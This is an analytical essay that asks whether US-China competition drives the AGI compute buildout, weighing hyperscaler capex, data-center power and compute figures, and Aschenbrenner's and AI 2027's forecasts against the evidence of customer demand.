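# Will US-China Competition Drive the Scale of the AGI Compute Buildout?

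## What is being built, and what it would mean for rivalry to drive it

The buildout of AI compute, or computing capacity, is the construction of data centers for training and running the most capable AI models, along with the chips, power supply and chip factories those data centers need. Several of the companies behind it say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Most of the large sites are in the United States. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the American share of the world's high-performance AI compute at around 75 percent in 2025. It projects that companies and governments worldwide will put almost $1 trillion into data centers in 2026.

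American politicians and executives often describe this construction as part of a race with China, but that doesn't show that the race causes it. A company might build the same data center at the same speed to serve its customers, and mention China only when applying for a permit. Estimating how much the rivalry adds means comparing the size of the actual buildout with the size it would have reached without the rivalry, which requires some measure of size.

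### Training clusters

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts its training examples well. This requires far more arithmetic than any single chip could do in a practical amount of time. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

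Developers therefore divide the work across a training cluster, thousands of chips linked to train one model. Each chip handles a share of the step, the chips exchange results, and the next step begins. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so builders pack the chips close together. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so newer sites use liquid cooling.

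Developers keep enlarging their clusters because larger training runs have so far produced more capable models. More compute lets a developer train a larger model or use more data, and prediction errors have fallen fairly regularly as compute has grown. But returns diminish, because each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the previous run's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. Better algorithms and data also improve models. Companies use the same data centers to train models, run experiments and serve customers, so the size of a site is not a reliable measure of the size of any one training run.

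### From chips to power to dollars

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The total is the number of chips times the operations per second each chip sustains times the length of the run in seconds. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, a little over ten times as much.

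Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the combined peak speed of a site's chips, measured in operations on 8-bit numbers, by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but warns against relying on arithmetic speed alone. Two chips with the same rating can differ in memory and in how fast they pass data to neighboring chips.

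The size of a whole site is usually measured by its power. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor and enough for around a million American homes. IT power is what the computing equipment needs. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, and Epoch AI assumes it is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power.

A recent expansion in Abilene, Texas, can be used to relate these units. The site is part of OpenAI's Stargate program, and Oracle owns the chips there. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records one step of the construction in its November 1, 2026 entry, which can be multiplied to scale it up to a gigawatt.

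| | Abilene expansion | Scaled to 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 chips | 100,800 | about 490,000 |
| IT power | 206 MW | 1,000 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 255,000 | about 1.24 million |
| Capital cost | $7.8 billion | about $38 billion |

Each B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other server and network equipment. Of the $38 billion, about $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. At peak speed, the gigawatt site could do the arithmetic for the Llama 3.1 training run in about four and a half hours, although no real run sustains peak speed.

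The dollar figure is the least certain in the table because Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying power by a standard cost per watt, without observing what Oracle paid. Estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary with the chips and the kind of power counted. Per gigawatt of facility power, Epoch AI's figure drops to about $30 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. For Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, the manufacturer Foxconn expects up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. An announcement of "one gigawatt" can therefore represent spending of anywhere from $30 billion to $60 billion.

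The same amount of power can also support quite different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW of IT power but only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Because the site runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, it has over a third less compute per gigawatt than Abilene. The gap is wider for the Chinese chips at the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. Comparing countries by gigawatts alone would therefore overstate China's relative compute.

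Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year. Most of that is the cost of capital equipment, spread over the equipment's life. If the chips and other IT equipment last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion.

### How large the buildout is now

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta account for much of the spending. Their combined capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, was $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Motley Fool figures cited by Quartz (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' results, puts their capex in the third quarter of 2026 alone at over $210 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports matching figures for Alphabet's and Microsoft's quarters and for Amazon's full-year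 forecast.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, as of January | Forecast for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
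| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Spending in 2026 should therefore be roughly three-quarters higher than in 2025. The comparison is approximate because Fitzgerald counts somewhat differently from Quartz; his figures imply about $250 billion for 2024. Microsoft's forecast was $175 billion in July, but the company lowered it because outside suppliers delivered data-center capacity late.

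Early guidance for 2027 is mostly qualitative. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless something slows the AI market. Alphabet's future purchase commitments give that estimate some support. They totaled $924 billion at the end of September, though they run over several years and include energy and inventory.

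The totals cover the companies' spending worldwide, and not all of it goes to AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that most of the company's $220 billion would go to AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for about 65 percent of its capex. The four-company total excludes other large builders such as Oracle and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure and puts American investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom.

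SpaceXAI owns the largest operating site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,246 MW and its compute at almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 took the lead recently, as New Carlisle still ranked first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* in early November. The lead is also uncertain, because it is only a factor of 1.2 and about one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

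Epoch AI reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It estimates that the record for compute has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The ranking of sites is less clear than this trend, but the largest now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 MW in 2028.

### Three claims about rivalry

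The claim that competition with China drives the AGI compute buildout can mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one in support of another. The spending claim is that rivalry explains a good part of today's capex. The siting claim is that rivalry changes where companies build and how soon they can switch the chips on, because governments that worry about China grant permits, grid connections and land more readily. The state-project claim is that rivalry will eventually push the US government into an AGI effort of its own, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo and far larger than what the market would build.

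We can test all of them by asking what would look different if China had no AI industry, meaning no leading developers, AI chipmakers or large clusters.

If the spending claim is right, then without China as a rival the four companies would be planning to spend noticeably less than $720–740 billion in 2026. Their budgets should also respond to Chinese models and construction, or exceed what customers and domestic competition could justify. If the budgets instead follow customer orders and the moves of other American firms, removing China would change little. Executives' statements in Washington are poor evidence either way, because a company that wants a permit has reason to cite China whatever determines its budget. Removing China would also end Chinese firms' competition for scarce chips and memory, which could let American companies build more.

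The siting claim could be true even if no capital spending depended on China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data center and found that a year's delay reduces an American site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million. Doubling electricity prices would reduce it by less. A typical large project takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. By these estimates, a government can offer developers more by shortening the wait than by subsidizing power. The test of the siting claim is whether officials would grant the same approvals as quickly if they could not cite Chinese competition.

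Companies seek speed even without a foreign threat. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI put gas turbines for its Colossus 2 data center just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval came faster there.

Changing where data centers are built also affects total capacity differently from changing how fast they are built. Moving a data center from Germany to Texas adds to world capacity only to the extent that it gets built sooner, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues explicitly say they want democracies to gain relative to China, not a faster buildout overall. A general change of pace would have a large effect. The single-site power record is doubling every ten months, so a one-year delay in the whole trend would leave the largest site at any given date with less than half the power it would otherwise have had.

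Today's capex cannot settle the state-project claim, because private companies pay for the large American sites. The question in this thought experiment is whether Washington would pool the companies' compute and add public money on that scale if no other country were close. It might do so to keep a dangerous technology under control, for instance, and then rivalry would not be the cause. For the claim to hold, the project would also have to be larger than what companies would have built by the same date. If private capex reaches a trillion dollars in 2027, a government that only took over existing data centers would change who controls the compute without adding any.

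The best-known statement of the state-project claim is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Other analysts attribute the spending to expected profits and competition among American firms. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* quotes Lee Sustar of the research firm Forrester, who attributes it to the apparent payoff of "AI leadership", without saying over whom. A smaller group thinks the same rivalry could lead Washington and Beijing to agree on restraint. China specialists disagree about whether Beijing is racing toward AGI. Many who study energy and semiconductors expect the supply of chips and power, along with local opposition, to determine the pace of the buildout, whatever either government wants.

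## The argument that rivalry will force a very large and fast buildout

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and that a single training cluster will cost over $1 trillion by around 2030. He expects compute to keep growing at its past rate, producing AGI in about 2027. AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, which would give the country that has it a decisive military advantage. The Chinese government would realize this and start a major effort of its own, and Washington would then pool the American companies' work in a state project.

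Aschenbrenner says he is mainly describing what will happen, although he also argues that the project is necessary. Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner also runs an investment firm that would profit from AI's growth before any government takeover.

### From compute growth to a state project

The first step of the argument, in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, is that the compute used in frontier training runs grew by roughly half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year for about fifteen years. An OOM is a factor of ten, so compute grew about 3.2-fold each year. Aschenbrenner takes his figures from Epoch AI, which estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2 took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2019 and that GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ in 2023. Most of the growth came from higher spending, because chips ordinarily improve by only 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade. Epoch AI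 more recently estimated fivefold growth a year, or about 0.7 OOMs, so the trend has not slowed since he wrote.

To get from compute to AGI, he adds two other sources of progress. The first is better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less compute and contribute another half OOM a year. The second is "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem in steps or operating a computer. Counting only physical compute and algorithms, he expects growth of about 5 OOMs, or 100,000-fold, between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was of similar size, and he compares it to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He thinks another such jump could plausibly produce AGI, by which he means a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

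This is a loose inference. Researchers have measured how prediction errors and test scores improve with compute, but those measurements don't show how many orders of magnitude separate a model that does well on tests from one that can do a researcher's job. Aschenbrenner concedes that his error bars are large and that progress could stall if developers run out of training text. He also thinks growth must slow in the early 2030s, when clusters would reach the limit of what companies and economies can afford. If so, most of the chance of reaching AGI soon falls in the years when spending can still multiply, which would give a government that accepts his argument a reason to hurry.

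The military step of the argument comes from Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to improve AI very quickly, and the resulting superintelligence to speed up weapons research in the same way. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader destroy an opponent's nuclear deterrent.

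The Gulf War shows the value of better weapons already in service. A country whose AI had just designed such weapons would still have to build them and train people to use them. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would automate the factories too, and that superhuman hacking might disable an opponent before any of this happened. His argument therefore depends on either fast progress in robotics or software that is decisive on its own.

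A company stops buying chips when it no longer expects them to pay for themselves. If the military step of the argument is right, a government that thinks it could lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to keep buying well past that point.

The *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 *Situational Awareness* describes the Chinese Communist Party as probably not yet fully convinced that AGI is coming, and he did not claim that China was already racing. He expected trillion-dollar plans and the automation of software engineering to convince the Party, after which China could compete by building more than the United States and stealing American algorithms. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. He estimated that Huawei's version cost two to three times as much for the same performance, which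 he thought China could afford, but he called the number of chips China could make an open question. China also had an advantage in electricity, having added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States has.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States both to build larger clusters and to guard its AI companies' secrets, but his emphasis on stolen algorithms partly undercuts the case for a larger buildout. He estimates that those secrets could soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. If so, the United States could protect more of its lead by guarding them than by building a cluster ten times the size, and probably at far lower cost.

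*The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, covers the last step. Aschenbrenner expects that by 2026 or 2027 some alarming event will change the mood in Washington, perhaps an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies inside American companies. As a precedent for a sudden response, he cites March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from inaction on Covid to appropriating more than 10 percent of GDP. The resulting government project could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than a nationalization. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

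Many of his reasons for such a project would still apply without China. He does not want a chief executive to command superintelligence, he doubts that competing startups will handle it safely, and he worries about North Korea and terrorists. Better security and a clear chain of command don't require more chips. He says the project would build the trillion-dollar cluster in record time, but the trend he projects already reaches that size around 2030. He never estimates how much larger or earlier a government buildout would be than the companies' own.

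The state project also depends on every step holding. If each step had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the project's chance would be about one in three. The first step alone would be enough to produce a large buildout.

### The size of the buildout he expects

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, extends the compute trend to 2030. Its first table gives what he calls rough figures for the largest training cluster in each year.

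| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Power comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4's cluster | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 1 OOM | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 2 OOMs | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 3 OOMs | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
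| 2030 | 4 OOMs | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW | over 20 percent of US electricity production |

The 2030 row follows from a few assumptions. Public estimates put GPT-4's cluster at about 25,000 A100 chips. An H100 is two to three times as fast, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. Growing by half an OOM a year for eight years adds 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, which brings the 2030 cluster to 100 million H100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner assumes 1 kilowatt for each, including cooling and networking, for a total of 100 GW. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that comes to 876 terawatt-hours, or about 21 percent of the roughly 4,250 that the United States produces in a year.

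He puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000 and assumes that chips make up half the cost of a cluster, so each H100-equivalent costs about $50,000 in total. A hundred million of them would cost $5 trillion at 2024 prices. He expects the compute a dollar buys to increase by about 35 percent a year, or sixfold by 2030, which would cut the cost to about $830 billion. He also expects developers to have to pay for new power plants, so "over $1 trillion" is a reasonable rounding.

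His second table covers worldwide AI investment and compares the chips needed with the 2024 output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

| Year | World AI investment | AI chips shipped, in H100-equivalents | Power as a share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's 2024 capacity for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
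| 2026 | about $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | about 25% |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | about 100 million | 20% | about 100% |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | several hundred million | 100% | four times |

The starting figure is based on Nvidia's data-center sales, which were approaching $100 billion a year. Chips are only about half the cost of a data center, so Aschenbrenner put total investment higher, at $100–200 billion. He projects that this total will roughly double each year. The largest clusters grow faster, about threefold a year, because he expects a few leading companies to take a rising share of the world's chips. Even so, the biggest cluster in 2030 costs only about an eighth of that year's investment. Much of the rest pays for serving customers and for competitors' clusters. The electricity column gives only a rough sense of scale, because some of the data centers would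 be abroad.

Aschenbrenner defends these amounts with historical comparisons. He expects investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of US GDP. British railway investment over the 1840s totaled about 40 percent of one year's GDP, and the United States borrowed more than 60 percent of GDP during the Second World War. The Manhattan and Apollo programs each peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year today, so a state project of that size would equal only a tenth of the annual investment he expects. To change the total much, the government would have to spend closer to wartime levels.

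He also thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less, and that the trillion-dollar cluster is for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proves harder than expected. So the last row of each table depends on companies and governments still wanting much more compute after AGI arrives.

### What rivalry does in the argument

No number in either table depends on China. Aschenbrenner argues that companies will invest because they expect to profit. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. He reasoned that if it kept doubling every six months, it would reach about $10 billion in early 2025, and a large technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. As a check, he calculated that if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers bought a $100-a-month AI add-on, it would bring in about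 $140 billion a year. For the later trillion-dollar cluster, he compared the cost with the tens of trillions of dollars that employers pay white-collar workers each year.

He brings up national security when he considers whether all this might fall short. "If nothing else," he writes, it "could well motivate a government project". In this essay, rivalry is a fallback reason to fund the buildout if revenue is lower than expected. It becomes the main reason for state involvement only in the later essays, once AI looks like a weapon.

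Rivalry matters more directly in his discussion of where to build and how fast. In 2024 he thought money was no longer the main constraint on the largest clusters. Developers were struggling to find power, land and permits, and some were considering the Persian Gulf, where governments were offering plenty of all three. He objects that a Gulf state could seize the data centers or let China steal the models. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the data centers there to storing finished nuclear weapons abroad.

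He therefore wants the clusters in the United States, or at least in close democratic allies, and thinks natural gas could power them. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate about 150 GW. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in less than a year, and about $100 billion worth of power plants. He argues that climate commitments, environmental review and slow permitting for power lines stand in the way. He wants the federal government to override these rules in the name of national security.

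Aschenbrenner gives little support to the claim that rivalry explains today's spending. He makes a strong case that rivalry should change where and how quickly companies build, but this is a recommendation, and companies may not follow it even if his revenue predictions come true. The state project is the part of his forecast that depends most on China, but it could have other causes.

### AI 2027's version of the race

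AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo (another former OpenAI researcher) and four co-authors, tells a similar story month by month. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, a stand-in for companies like DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. OpenBrain's latest public model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The company's new data centers could complete a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 500 times the scenario's figure for GPT-4, in 150 days.

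OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both China and other American companies. Its competitors are three to nine months behind and are building giant data centers to keep up. Domestic competition could therefore explain much of OpenBrain's construction even without DeepCent.

AI 2027's supplement *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold by December 2027, from about 500,000 H100-equivalents to as many as 20 million. A factor of ten comes from growth in the world's total stock of AI chips. The remaining factor of four comes from the company's rising share of that stock, as the largest two or three developers go from 5–10 percent each to 15–20 percent.

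In the scenario, China keeps about 12 percent of the world's compute by smuggling restricted chips, buying older ones legally and making its own, which are about three years behind. The government gathers this compute into one national effort. If OpenBrain's 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents are 15–20 percent of the world total in late 2027, the total is about 100 million and China's share is about 12 million. If several companies split that share, each would be far behind OpenBrain, but a single effort would have 60 to 80 percent of OpenBrain's compute. Pooling would therefore make China a serious competitor without increasing the world's supply of chips.

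The American response is also largely a reorganization. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary, the US government starts taking AI seriously in early 2027, perhaps after seeing what it could do in cyberwarfare, and draws the companies into a relationship something like a defense contractor's. China starts taking AI seriously at about the same time, steals the leading American model and stays almost level with the US. An arms race follows, but by then the leading company has already planned or built much of its compute for commercial reasons.

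AI 2027's projection of 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents for the leading company looks high but not absurd. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-center capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, using 12 GW as an example. With the chips in the Abilene expansion, 12 GW would provide roughly 11 to 15 million H100-equivalents, depending on whether the 12 GW includes cooling and other overheads. OpenAI could fall short of its plan, and some of its capacity will use older chips, but chips newer than Abilene's would raise the total.

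### The forecasts compared with 2026

Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 can now be compared with the actual buildout. The cost per H100-equivalent in the table is calculated from his starting price of $50,000 and two years of improvement at 35 percent a year, and is not a figure he gave himself.

| | Aschenbrenner's 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment | about $500 billion worldwide | $720–740 billion in forecast capex at four companies, not all for AI |
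| Power of the largest cluster | about 1 GW | 1.25 GW of IT power at Colossus 2 |
| Compute of the largest cluster | about 1 million H100-equivalents | almost 1.5 million at Colossus 2 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $27,000 | about $31,000 at Abilene |
| One company's annual AI revenue | $100 billion by mid-2026 | probably below that |

Investment is at or above his path. If all four companies put about 65 percent of their capex into AI, the share Amazon puts into its cloud division, they would spend about $475 billion on AI in 2026. That alone is close to his figure for the entire world. Between 2024 and 2026 the four companies' capex grew about 1.8-fold a year, the same rate as in his table. For investment to reach $2 trillion in 2028, their capex would need to grow about 1.65-fold a year if nobody else invested, and less if others did.

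The largest site, Colossus 2, is also slightly ahead of Aschenbrenner's 2026 cluster, though it may not work as a single training cluster. Earlier data fit his trend too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyzes 500 systems, lists xAI's first Colossus as the leader in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and 300 MW. Aschenbrenner's trend gives about 316 MW at the midpoint between his 2024 and 2026 figures.

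The 2028 row looks much harder to reach. Power would have to grow tenfold in two years, doubling about every seven months instead of the recent ten. At the recent pace, the largest site would use about 6.6 GW in late 2028. The largest site now under construction should reach only 2.3 GW that year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that power doubled once a year from 2019 to March 2025. Aschenbrenner expected developers to use the full 10 GW even with more efficient chips, and to get more compute from it. Developers could still reach that scale by training one model across several sites, a possibility he mentions in a footnote.

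Revenue came close to Leopold Aschenbrenner's expectations but was somewhat late. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), a scorecard of his predictions posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March, gives $60 billion as the most generous estimate of one company's annual revenue rate. Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis. Later press reports give higher figures. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) puts Anthropic above $65 billion at the end of July. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and reports a month earlier had put OpenAI only a little above $40 billion.

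If the Axios figure is right, OpenAI's revenue has grown at the rate Aschenbrenner assumed. Doubling $2 billion every six months from February 2024 gives $64 billion in August 2026. His $100 billion milestone was optimistic even at that rate, and he had a larger company such as Google or Microsoft in mind. Still, the revenue growth that he thought would justify the investment has largely happened.

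He has been less accurate about open models, whose developers publish the trained numbers, or weights, so that anyone can run them. Aschenbrenner expected a few American companies to pull far ahead by keeping their algorithms secret, leaving open models "a couple years behind". A second forum scorecard, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026), estimates that the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max trail the best proprietary ones by three to six months. Edison wrote it with substantial help from AI and does not show how he measured the gap, so the range is only a rough guide. But even if the real lag were twice as long, it would still be well short of two years. One commenter replied that the best models remain proprietary and that investors are clearly paying for that lead.

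It is unclear whether this weakens or strengthens the case for building more. If China can match American models within months, the lead from a larger cluster is shorter, and a government has less reason to pay for one. But if algorithms spread this easily, compute may be the only lasting advantage the United States has, which would be a reason to build more. The second possibility is closer to Aschenbrenner's conclusion, though he thought secret algorithms would matter more than a larger cluster.

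The political predictions have the weakest record so far. As of May 2026, Dubach found no merger of the AI companies, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies building AGI together. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, used the language of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to speed up science by using AI in the Energy Department's laboratories. The $500 billion Stargate plan comes from private investors and companies, not Congress. According to the British think tank Chatham House, the Pentagon has become a larger customer, and it now has contracts with several AI companies and a platform that gives its 3 million staff access to their models. Buying this access is a much smaller commitment than funding the clusters.

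Washington also went against Aschenbrenner's advice on China and the Gulf. Dubach notes that in late 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China for 25 percent of the revenue, and that his administration approved the export of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Companies did turn to natural gas, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but they needed the power regardless of Washington's views on China. Meta, for example, ordered ten gas plants for one site in Louisiana.

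He always expected the government to act late and allowed until the end of 2028 for the state project, so its absence in 2026 does not refute him. But even without the project, investment reached the level he predicted for 2026, and it did so while Washington was relaxing its controls on chips for China.

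## The argument that profits and competition between companies drive the spending

The simplest explanation for why companies have spent this much without a state project is that customers want more AI computing than the companies can supply, and each company fears losing them to another American firm. On this account, competition with China matters mainly in Washington policy debates. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, and his co-authors argue that American companies have promoted the idea of a race with China to win lighter regulation, government contracts and support for infrastructure.

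### What customers have ordered

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out computing through their cloud divisions, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. All three divisions grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Amazon (2026) reports that AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years. According to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil*, Azure grew 42 percent and Google Cloud 82 percent in the second quarter, and both easily exceeded those rates in the third.

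The table shows this growth alongside each company's backlog (contracts that customers have signed but the company has not yet fulfilled) and free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex).

| | Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth over a year | Backlog | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $33.2 billion | 48% | $677 billion | +$18.6 billion |
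| Alphabet | $30.7 billion | 103% | $561 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | no comparable figure | – | – | −$2.1 billion |

The backlogs total about $1.8 trillion, roughly three times what these three cloud companies expect to invest in 2026. Alphabet expects to collect more than 55 percent of Google Cloud's backlog within two years, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). That would be over $150 billion a year, compared with about $123 billion at the division's current rate.

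The backlog is weaker evidence of demand than its size suggests. Microsoft's backlog includes ordinary business software, and much of its recent growth came from a single commitment by OpenAI. Amazon's list of new AWS contracts includes Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle, all of which build or supply AI infrastructure. Some of these customers will pay with money they have raised from investors. Microsoft's backlog also did not grow between June and September, and its new bookings were 12 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), a repost of market commentary.

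Demand from companies outside the industry looks solid so far. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a survey of 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73 percent expected to raise it, although many thought the payoff would take years. Fortune 500 companies increased their spending on Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, almost sevenfold in a year.

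Executives give investors the same explanation. In *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, by D'Innocenzio (2026), Jassy says that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up." He expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise its annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. A Chinese-language account of the same earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* by 鲍 (2026), reports that he called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said Amazon must invest to keep its lead.

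These statements have the opposite bias from statements in Washington, because shareholders want to hear about profit. Microsoft's purchases are harder to dismiss. About 75 percent of its capex in the quarter went to chips and other short-lived equipment, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Such equipment starts earning soon after installation. A company preparing for a long national contest, and less concerned with near-term revenue, would probably put more into land, buildings and power.

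Meta fits the customer explanation least well, because it earns most of its money from advertising. Its AI spending may already be helping the ad business, since its revenue rose 26 percent in the third quarter and the average price per ad rose 14 percent. But in the company's earnings release, Meta (2026), Mark Zuckerberg describes the goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Meta is spending partly on a product that few people yet pay for, so its budget depends more on what it thinks competitors will do.

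Most of those competitors are American. Investors worry that Google's models are falling behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that ChatGPT and Meta's Muse will take users from Google Search. On the morning of its October results, Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts that the company was again "leading at the frontier". CNA reports that Alphabet's shareholders feared both that it was overspending and that it would fall behind by spending too little.

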